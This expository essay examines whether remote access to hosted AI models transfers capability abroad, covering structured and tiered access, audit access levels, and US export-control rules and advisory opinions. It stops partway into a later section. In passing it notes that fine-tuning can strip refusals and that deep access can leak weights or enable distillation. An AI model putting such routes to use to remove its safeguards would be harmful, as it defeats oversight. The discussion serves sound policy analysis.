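# Remote access to AI models and the transfer of capability

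## Holding a model and using one remotely

A company that has trained an AI model can supply it to others in two ways. It can give customers the model's files to copy and run on machines they choose. Or it can keep the files and let customers send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers. Governments that want to restrict who obtains certain capabilities have long had rules for the first kind of supply, since machines, software and blueprints have crossed borders for generations. Whether remote access also transfers something abroad, and if so what, is still in dispute.

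For example, a software developer in Toronto might use a model that her employer pays to access and that runs on servers in the United States. She asks it for a program that reads the firm's payment records and flags any invoice paid twice. A few seconds later she has forty lines of working code in Toronto, while the model itself is still on the American servers.

### One request, step by step

Her own computer does little more than send her prompt (the text of the request and a pasted sample of the payment file) to the provider's API, along with a key that identifies the account. The API is the interface through which a customer's software exchanges messages with a hosted model. The first information to cross the border is therefore her own, sent south.

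On the provider's servers, software splits the prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes a model of this kind as a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. Training adjusts those strengths until the outputs are good. To answer the developer, the chips combine the numbers for her prompt with the weights, layer by layer, to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token until the program is complete. This computation, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

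Only a small amount of text comes back to Toronto. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per weight, that makes a file of 2.8 terabytes. Forty lines of code take up perhaps two kilobytes, less than a billionth as much.

Using a model remotely usually leaves a record of the exchange. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and may keep an exchange for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to catch abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. It lets some approved customers keep their content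 out of the logs. If a customer uses an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud service, the retained data stays in Amazon's environment.

The developer ends up with a program on her laptop that she can run, copy and change without asking anybody. The provider still has the weights and a record of her requests, and can refuse the next one.

By default, Anthropic may run a request in any available part of the world, not only on servers in the United States. Customers can restrict processing to the United States for 1.1 times the standard price, and each response includes a field that shows where the computation took place (Anthropic, *Data residency*). OpenAI offers a Canadian region but only stores data there. The model runs elsewhere, so a Toronto firm that chooses to store its data in Canada still sends its prompts abroad.

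### Forms of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways of sharing a model by how much the developer releases. At one extreme, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the other, anyone can download the weights, training data and code and use them freely. Arguments about borders also depend on where the weights and chips are and on what the model can do besides write text, so the list of forms of access that matter here is slightly different.

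Downloading a model's weights is the most complete form of holding it. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama 4 or DeepSeek with R1, publish the weights for anyone to copy. If the Toronto firm had downloaded such a model and owned enough computing power to run it, the exchange about double payments would have taken place inside its own building, with no record anywhere else.

A provider can also place a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre, its own or a partner's, and serve customers from there. OpenAI runs some of its models in Europe and in the United Arab Emirates. Inference needs the weights nearby, so running a model in the Emirates requires a copy of its weights there. The model has then crossed a border, but the customer still has not received it and may notice no difference in the service.

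The developer in Toronto used hosted queries, in which a user sends a prompt through an app or an API and gets back an answer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples so that it gets better at a particular job. A customer can fine-tune downloaded weights, but some providers also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. For example, the developer could upload a few hundred samples of her firm's preferred style of code. The provider would run the extra training and give her a name to use when sending prompts to the adjusted model, but the adjusted weights would stay on the provider's machines.

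An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model and its tools can run in different places. Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files operate on the customer's machine, while its code-execution tool runs on the provider's side. If the developer had told an agent to repair the payment system instead of asking for a program, the model would have generated each command in the United States, and the command would have taken effect in Toronto.

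Renting chips is an unusual case because the provider supplies computing power but no model. The customer leases time on advanced processors in someone else's data centre and uses its own software and data to train or run whatever models it likes.

### Items, services and licences

Export controls are rules that require government approval before certain things go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules apply to items, which BIS (2020) describes in its summary for exporters as commodities, software or technology (roughly, technical know-how). Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Even a gift can need one. The exporter has to determine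 whether a licence is required before sending anything.

Under a licence requirement, an exporter must apply for permission and hold the shipment until it is granted, which may never happen. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also help review applications, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a workable number for physical goods such as machine tools. A popular hosted model serves far more people than that in a day, most of them strangers to the provider. Requiring a licence for every foreign user would in practice shut most of them out until someone found a way to sort them.

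The difference between an item and a service is easier to see in a machine shop. A shop in Ohio can sell a Canadian firm a milling machine, or it can keep the machine and mill parts to the firm's drawings. If it sells the machine, an item crosses the border once, and the Canadians can then make any part they like. A control on the machine does most of its work at that one moment, though American rules also cover a later resale to a third country. If the shop keeps the machine, the Canadian firm is buying a service. A control on the service attaches to a continuing relationship: the shop has to know who its customers are, and it can stop between one part and the next. (The parts are items too, and a government may care a great deal about some of them and not at all about others.)

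For years BIS treated the remote use of software as a service. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS consistently held that using a program on someone else's servers, without receiving technology or source code, was not an export. Hosted AI strains that distinction because the service is so capable. An essay in Tech Policy Press attributes the difficulty to the form of the rules, which legislators built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can call a hosted model at any time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what moves as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". That is a fair description of the Toronto case, but it depends heavily on what "capability" means.

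### The model, the ability and the result

The model is the weights together with the code that runs them. A result is one output, such as the forty lines of code. An ability is the power to come back tomorrow with a different problem and get working code again. Someone who holds the model and has the chips to run it has received a lasting transfer, because they keep that ability whatever the model's original developer does. The developer in Toronto has revocable use, because she can get new results only while the provider keeps serving her.

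Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, makes nearly the same distinctions when he lists what an export control on AI might cover: the weights alone, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any access to the running model. His categories describe what a regulator might target, but they also match what a user might receive. The choice among them matters because a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary customers.

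A person can have one of the three things without the others. Somebody who downloads a 2.8-terabyte model onto an office computer has the model but can do nothing with it. Somebody can also gain a lasting ability without having the model, because a single result may provide it. The developer's program will keep finding double payments every night even if she loses her account, though she could no longer commission new software. Nobody would worry about her keeping that program. But if the forty lines had been a working tool for breaking into a power company, that one result might have been everything a government wanted to keep from leaving the country, and cutting off her account afterwards would achieve little. With enough answers from one model, a customer may also be able to train another to imitate it, a technique called distillation.

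Whether remote access transfers capability depends on which capability is meant. The following comparison of the forms of access assumes that the provider cuts the user off.

| Form of access | Does the user receive the model? | Can the user still get new results after the cut-off? | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | The model and everything made with it |
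| Weights hosted abroad | No, though a copy sits in the foreign data centre | No, unless the host goes on serving without the provider's consent | Past answers |
| Fine-tuning through an API | No, the adjusted weights stay with the provider | No | Past answers and the user's own training examples |
| Hosted queries | No | No | Past answers |
| Agents with tools | No | No | Past answers, finished software and changes already made to other systems |
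| Rented chips | The landlord supplies none | Yes, on other chips, if the user has copied out the weights | Any model the user trained and took away |

### What depends on the answer

The distinction between holding a model and using it remotely affects which laws apply to a provider. If only the model itself counts as an export, a company can sell foreigners access to a hosted model without coming under the export rules for items. If remote use also counts, those rules cover its service to every foreign customer. European law on AI products applies according to where a product is marketed, so a provider with customers in the Union may have duties there even if its weights stay in California.

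Remote access also changes who must ask for permission. For files, it is the sender. For a hosted model, it would be the provider, which would have to know where its users are and perhaps their citizenship. With rented computing power, the duty extends to the data centre, even though the customer may never handle a chip. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises one part of it as a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

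A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Websites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already stored the files can go on using and sharing them. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix, whereas a provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model. When a US order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone within hours. Canadians had access to one of them, Fable, again by 2 July (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*).

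To a customer, this looks less like a safeguard. Woodward and Rogoyski regard access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies, and they consider dependence on it a national security exposure. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers working from Canada, much like the one in Toronto, lost access to Fable and sued the US. In its court filing, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", and argued that the market moves so fast that it could never make up the ground it lost while the model was unavailable.

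## What structured-access proposals mean by access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers who fear misuse of a model should keep the files and let people use it through an interface the developer controls. It compared the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Some safety researchers were recommending hosted models because a provider can withdraw them, four years before Legion lost its main tool overnight.

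Shevlane's proposal responded to a debate among AI researchers about publication norms, meaning which models, code and findings a laboratory should publish or hold back. Shevlane thought the question too narrow, because leaving something out of a release rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers had built a chatbot called DialoGPT and worried that it often wrote offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The release didn't work as published, but anyone who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot. Publication is also hard to correct, because the developer cannot recall the files or choose who receives them next.

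### Supplying the tool without the file

A trained model is a file that people can copy, study and run on a suitable computer. Structured access means letting people use the model without giving them the file. The developer therefore has to separate four abilities that a download provides together: using the model, modifying it, inspecting it and reproducing it.

Controls on use determine who may use the model for what purposes. Some are built into the model, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. OpenAI relied heavily on procedures for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case whether they could use the model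 to write social media posts.

Controls on modifying and reproducing a model protect the controls on its use. A customer who can retrain the model can train it not to refuse requests, and one who can build a copy can leave out the refusals. The developer can still allow some modifications by checking what the customer wants and then making the changes on its own machines. Similarly, a researcher can inspect the model's internals by sending the developer an analysis program to run and getting back the results. The developer can also cap the number of queries to hinder distillation.

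Shevlane considered enforcing these restrictions on copies running on the customer's own hardware. Engineers had found ways to make a model's performance collapse if anyone alters its weights, and to encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. He still called local enforcement "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the machine. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor what people ask, block those who break the rules, and change the rules when a use turns out to be dangerous.

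Shevlane wants limits on what people do through the interface even when the developer keeps the model's weights private, because he thinks people can use a model to do harm without having its weights.

One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge. Shevlane answers that a download lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over the decisions about access. In June 2026 a government did step in, but it published no criteria, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so taking the decision away from the company did not by itself make anyone accountable for it.

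### From release to access

A year after Shevlane's proposal, Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) ranked developers' release options by openness. The most closed option is to let nobody outside the organisation use the system. The next is staged release, in which the developer releases a system gradually, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The next two are hosted access, which lets people type requests into a page, and API access, which may add functions such as fine-tuning. Downloadable models are more open still, and the most open systems are those whose developers publish everything, including the training data.

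A developer cannot always keep a model at the level of access it has chosen. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also doubts that a developer can reliably restrict downloads to approved people, since a researcher can send the files to a colleague. She thinks such restrictions still have some value as an obstacle.

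The gradient describes what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that this differs from access, which depends on whether people have the money and hardware to run a system, whether they have the skill or interface to operate it, and whether it works well for their purposes (in their own language, for instance). Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it, even at reduced precision, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each. A customer could instead pay a hosting company $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. For most people, then, the hosted version was the accessible one. It was also less dependable, because a host can change a model without notice, while a local copy stays the same. A local copy also runs without outside monitoring.

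*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies the distinction to dates. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but a small hospital might still have been unable to run them. The paper recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular kind of user has it working.

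### Tiers of users

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus more on who is asking for a model than on how the developer ships it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends "differential access" to models that are good at hacking, to give network defenders a lead over attackers. Developers would promote access to weaker capabilities, even by publishing the model. They would manage access to stronger ones by checking customers' identities and limiting what each can do, and they would deny the strongest to all but a few. Anthropic and OpenAI now run similar programmes for vetted customers. In the strictest of the report's sample schemes, the operator of a powerful model, perhaps a government, lets almost nobody else use it but runs simulated attacks with it on other organisations' networks. Those organisations learn where their networks are weak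 without querying the model themselves.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting all AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use the first tier anonymously and download the weights. Users of the second would face stricter checks as the systems became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the third, and the provider would log what they did. Each system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. A company therefore could not move a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want public institutes, not developers, to assign the tiers. Across borders they would rely on a standards body like the one for internet protocols,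 although such a body could not make governments follow the criteria it published.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello in which access to a biological AI tool depends on the risk the tool poses.

### Why auditors want more than answers

People who study a model's safety often need to see how it arrives at its answers, while most customers want only the answers. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access their work required. They distinguished sampling (sending prompts and collecting the output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. Of 15 papers that evaluated models, five relied on an API alone,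 but none of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, did so. One researcher who lacked background information attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights. The auditor can then fine-tune the model, which can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

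Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the model, she might try a thousand conversations and find no pandering, but she would still know little about the conversations she did not try. If she can examine the model's internals and finds that it does not represent whether a user is liberal or conservative, she has much better evidence that it will not tailor its answers.

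*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a case for black-box audits, in which auditors query a system without access to its internals. Queries show how the system would behave in practice, and an auditor can interpret the results without understanding how the system works internally. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

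Deeper access also reveals more to someone trying to steal a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that someone with fuller access to the internals might even recover weights. The paper proposes three levels of access for evaluators, from queries with minimal information to full access to the internals. It matches these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

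Casper and colleagues suggest limiting the danger through what they call de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. An auditor abroad could then study the model more closely than any paying customer, but she would lose access if the provider closed her account.

### Six tests

These arrangements can be more open in one respect and more closed in another, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. A customer can run a copy locked with a secret key on their own machine, where the provider cannot monitor it, but cannot alter it. An auditor with de facto white-box access can alter the model and look inside it, but only on the provider's servers and while the provider monitors the work. It is more useful to ask six separate questions about the recipient.

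1. Can it run the model without the provider? Someone with the file can, and someone who only borrows the tool cannot.
2. Can it keep the model after a cut-off? A key that expires after a year shows why this is a separate question, since until then the copy runs on the customer's machine.
3. Can it change the model, and so perhaps remove the safeguards?
4. Can it inspect the internals, as auditors want to?
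5. Can it pass the model on to people the provider would have refused?
6. Can it act unobserved, or does the provider see how it uses the model?

Every recipient keeps the answers it already has, so the table scores only the model.

| Form of access | Run without the provider | Keep after a cut-off | Change | Inspect | Pass on | Act unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only, no queries | No | No | No | No | No | No |
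| Hosted queries | No | No | No | No | Only by sharing the account | No |
| Agents with tools | No | No | No | No | Only by sharing the account | Partly |
| Fine-tuning through an API | No | No | Within limits | No | Only by sharing the account | No |
| De facto white-box access | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Locked local copy | While the key is valid | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weights hosted abroad: the customer | No | No | No | No | Only by sharing the account | No |
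| Weights hosted abroad: a partner that runs the data centre | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Rented chips with the tenant's own model | Yes, on other chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, with enough chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The locked copy keeps its scores only while the lock holds. A foreign partner might pass every test or none, depending on whether the provider has left the partner able to read the weights. An agent's provider sees the commands the model issues but may not see everything they do on the customer's machines. For rented chips, the scores apply to the model the tenant brought, not to the computing power, which the tenant loses when the lease ends.

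### Whether access is itself a transfer

An ordinary user of a hosted model fails nearly all of these tests. There is an argument that these failures do not matter. If a capability is the ability to get a result, and a hosted user gets the result, then the capability has supposedly passed to the user, wherever the weights are.

The first premise seems mostly right, since governments that worry about models worry about what people can do with them, not about the files of numbers themselves. But that premise is about being *able* to get a result, while the second is only about getting one. Shevlane recounts that in 2020 the AI company DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about the structure of the COVID-19 virus's proteins, without building an interface for them to use the model. The biologists had these results but could not request a prediction for another protein.

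The argument has a gap unless its second premise is that a user of a hosted model can get results. That is true only as long as the provider agrees to give access. The conclusion is subject to the same condition, so the capability seems to be lent to the user rather than transferred.

The second premise can also fail outright. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), which discusses giving network defenders early access to models that can hack, observes that a hospital or utility also needs skilled staff, money and the capacity to supervise a new tool without disrupting its work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that Anthropic's Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital could therefore have a valid account without its network being any safer. These barriers should only slightly reassure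 a government worried about attackers, because Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think attackers face fewer of them than most defenders do.

How well the argument holds depends on the customer. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B and owns eight suitable chips can get new results whenever she likes and give the model to a friend, and Meta cannot stop her. The capability has passed to her on any interpretation. Without chips of her own, she cannot get results until she rents some.

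Another customer subscribes to a hosted model for a year. During that year he can get most of what the downloader can, and possibly better work, since the strongest models are available only through hosted access. The argument describes his position well during the subscription but poorly after it lapses, because he can then get nothing new.

A third customer needs only one answer, the structure of a protein on which her company will base a drug. She opens an account, gets the structure and never comes back. She cannot run, keep, change or inspect the model, but she already has what she needed and would lose nothing if the provider closed her account.

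A government that relies on foreign models has reason to reject the argument, at least for the subscriber, because it can object that an ability somebody else can switch off is not really its own. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems, which they would probably not have done if they had thought that using GPS gave them a satellite navigation capability of their own.

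Someone who downloads a model still depends on others, though less than a subscriber does. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so downloaders in most of the world will have to import chips or rent them from abroad. If one chip provider turns them away, however, they can take the same model to another, whereas a subscriber needs the consent of one particular company and its government.

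The objection holds for future results, but some results stay useful after access ends. A ship's GPS position is out of date within minutes, whereas a map that surveyors made with GPS stays useful for years after the signal is lost. Hosted models produce both kinds of result. The defenders whom Ee and Kraprayoon describe use their head start to find and repair software flaws, and those repairs remain if access ends. Customers can also use a model's answers for distillation, which Bucknall and Trager described in 2023 as a cheap way for a model's abilities to spread. A customer who expects to lose access therefore has good reason to ask now for whatever will still be useful afterwards.

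## Export, release and deemed export in US law

Under American export law, an export occurs when an item leaves the country or a foreigner learns controlled know-how, regardless of whether a customer abroad has gained a capability. A company can therefore make an export by sharing such know-how with a foreign engineer in its own American office. On the traditional reading, serving foreigners from an American server is not in itself an export.

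BIS wrote most of the current definitions in 2016, when it updated the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for cloud storage. By then it had answered letters from companies that rented out computers or hosted software, and those answers still shape the argument about hosted AI.

### Exports with and without a border

Section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which sets out what the regulations cover, defines an export. In the version in force in August 2026, an ordinary export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means. Mailing a machine, carrying a hard drive or emailing a file out of the country all count.

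A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a release to an engineer who was born in India, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Seattle on a visa would be an export to Canada. If she had a green card, she would not count as a foreign person. A parallel rule covers releases abroad, so a French firm that shows controlled American drawings to a Brazilian employee in Lyon may be making a deemed reexport to Brazil.

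Many exports need no licence. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, and every other item subject to the rules is classed as EAR99. An EAR99 item usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed destination or if the recipient or use raises concern.

Under section 734.18, some transfers are not exports. For example, a company can send or store unclassified technology or software abroad without this counting as an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could keep a backup of its weights in Dublin under these conditions. Serving customers from Dublin is harder to fit within this exclusion, because the chips there would have to process the weights unencrypted.

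### What a release has to reveal

Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when somebody exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing.

Seeing an item counts as a release only if it "reveals" technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that seeing an item briefly may not be enough. A visitor who walks past a machine in a factory, for example, may learn nothing about how to build one. BIS also excluded "theoretical or potential access", because such access does not reveal anything. A release occurs only if the foreign person later sees the technology.

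Three commenters on the draft rule worried that the text did not make the point about potential access explicit enough. BIS thought the intent was clear and left the wording alone, so the point appears only in its explanation of the rule. Another commenter objected to a phrase about information "gleaned" through inspection, because what people glean depends on their abilities, which an exporter cannot know. BIS changed the word to "revealed". This change could matter a great deal for AI. A rival laboratory might infer far more from a million answers than the developer in Toronto could, but the amended wording points to what the provider discloses rather than what the user can infer.

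Under section 734.17, a company exports controlled encryption software if it merely makes the code available for transfer abroad, for instance on a website, without adequate precautions such as checking where requests come from. BIS wrote an explicit rule about potential access for this one class of software, which makes it harder to read such a rule into the general definition of release.

The 2016 rule also makes a person who uses a password to reach controlled technology responsible for the release, even if they did not know the technology was controlled. If a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker, not the database's owner, has caused the release. But someone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as they would to hand over the technology itself.

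### Know-how, source code and object code

Section 772.1 defines technology as information "necessary" for an item's development, production or use, or for one of six narrower activities such as operating or repairing it. Some entries on the control list cover only technology for "use", and BIS requires such technology to include information for all six activities. A guide to writing good prompts explains how to operate a model but not how to overhaul one, so such an entry would not cover it.

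Many entries cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the know-how that is "peculiarly responsible" for the features that make the item controlled. BIS gives the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for a military aircraft. The know-how common to both switches stays in the civil category, and only the know-how added for the military version falls under the stricter entry. By the same reasoning, if BIS ever listed AI models above a certain level of hacking ability, the entry would cover a method that specifically produced that ability, while general knowledge of how to train a neural network should stay outside it.

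BIS applies the deemed-export rule to source code, as it does to technology, but not to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. This distinction makes sense if the rule is meant to control what foreigners learn. Someone who reads the source code can see how the program works, whereas someone with only the object code can run the program but would have to work hard to figure out how it works.

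The exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States. A company in Boston can give a Chinese employee a compiled simulation program to run at her desk without making a deemed export, but emailing the same file to Shanghai is an ordinary export of software.

Model weights do not fit well into either category. They resemble object code in that a machine uses them and people cannot read them as instructions. But no programmer wrote a readable version first, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. In January 2025 BIS listed the weights of certain advanced models under the code 4E091, where the E marks the entry as technology and a D would mark it as software. BIS never enforced the rule that created this entry, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule removed it. The control list therefore no longer classifies weights as either technology or software.

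### The 2009 opinion on computing capacity

The first company to get an answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about cloud computing rented out computing power over the internet. Its customers ran programs on their own data, and the company told BIS that it could not see which applications they were running. BIS (2009) concluded that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the company was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The company therefore did not have to ask customers about their nationality.

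The company also asked whether it was exporting the results of its customers' computations. BIS answered that the exporter is the person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and gets the main benefit from it. The benefit here went to the customer, so the provider was normally not the exporter. The customer could not be the exporter either, because he was not in the United States. On the facts in the letter, results could therefore leave the country without anyone counting as the exporter. Lawyers still advised customers to be careful. Nixon Peabody (2011) read the opinion as putting most of the responsibility for compliance on customers.

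A provider would still be exporting if it sent customers controlled software, or manuals and advice that were not public. It would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen. According to DeButts (2014), a provider does not have to police its servers, but it is responsible for what it does know.

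All this fits rented chips better than hosted models. A company that hosts a model supplies the program as well as the computing power, and it often keeps the prompts and answers for weeks. It cannot easily claim not to know what its customers are doing, and if its safety systems flag a customer who seems to be working on a nerve agent, it may have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The opinion still supports the distinction between a service and an item, but a hosted model is quite different from the service BIS considered.

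Companies could export certain powerful computers without an individual licence if they kept nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them. BIS also held that this condition did not apply to a cloud that spread its work over many machines, when nobody could tell which machine a given person was using. Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to shut out all its users because it could not sort them by nationality.

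### The 2011 opinion on foreign administrators

A cloud provider's staff may include foreign nationals who can see what customers store on its servers. In January 2011 BIS held that a provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintained its systems and monitored customers' controlled technology. BIS reasoned that the provider was not an exporter under the 2009 opinion, so it "would not be making a 'deemed export'" (quoted in Export Law Blog, *Once More Unto the Breach*, 2011).

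Clif Burns, the lawyer who wrote that post, objected that a company can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, by letting a foreigner see controlled technology. On the text of the rules, he seems to be right. The definition of an exporter that BIS used in 2009 concerns sending items out of the United States, whereas a deemed export occurs when a foreign person inside the country receives technology or source code. BIS may have had good practical reasons for sparing cloud providers, but its conclusion does not follow from its premise that they are not exporters.

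The opinion also left open who was responsible if an administrator did read controlled technology. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, concluded by elimination that it was the customer, since BIS had excused the provider and the administrator could not export technology to himself, although customers rarely know who looks after the servers. *Cloud Computing* also noted that BIS had not considered the provider's other foreign employees.

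The 2016 rule changed this analysis in two ways. Since potential access is not a release, an administrator who could open a customer's files but never does has received nothing. This is a better reason for the 2011 result than the one BIS gave. If she does open them, she may be the one who needed permission, because section 734.15(b) now covers anyone who causes a release "to yourself or another person". Braverman and Wong's argument by elimination therefore no longer works.

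A more basic limit for AI companies is that the opinion concerned technology customers had put on the provider's machines. It therefore gives little protection to a developer that shows its own weights and training code to foreign staff.

### The 2014 opinion on software in the cloud

The closest precedent for a hosted model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company asked whether the 2009 opinion also covered an app store whose customers would use each application, with all its features, on the provider's servers and never download it. The bureau answered that no software had been exported. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back.

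BIS applied this reasoning even to encryption programs that a company needs a licence to supply to certain foreign governments. It saw no basis for requiring a licence if officials of those governments used such a program on a server in the United States.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view of exports. It pointed out that someone using Photoshop on a remote server can do everything he could with a copy on his own hard drive, apart from a slight lag. It also warned providers that the Treasury Department's sanctions apply separately, so a company that lets someone in Iran use its program may have supplied an illegal service even if BIS considers that it exported no software.

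BIS qualified its 2014 opinion by noting that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not elaborate. This hardly matters for a photo editor, which returns the customer's own picture with the colours changed, but a language model can return information that the customer never had. If that information is controlled technology, the opinion does not protect the provider who sends it.

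### How much weight the opinions carry

All three opinions were still on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page in May 2026. But they answer specific companies' questions about specific facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could produce different obligations. Under section 734.3(d) of the rules, nobody may treat an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

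The policy that remote use is not an export has outlasted the individual letters. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says the policy applies when the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's lawyers think the rule of November 2026 narrows the policy considerably but does not overturn it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies the new licence requirement for data centres to the export or transfer of the chips, and treats the service as something the chips will be used for. This lets BIS restrict remote computing without declaring it an export.

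### Four people who deal with one model

Suppose that an American developer keeps an unpublished model on servers in California, and that BIS has sent the developer no special order about it. Publication would change the analysis, because published software and technology are mostly outside the rules.

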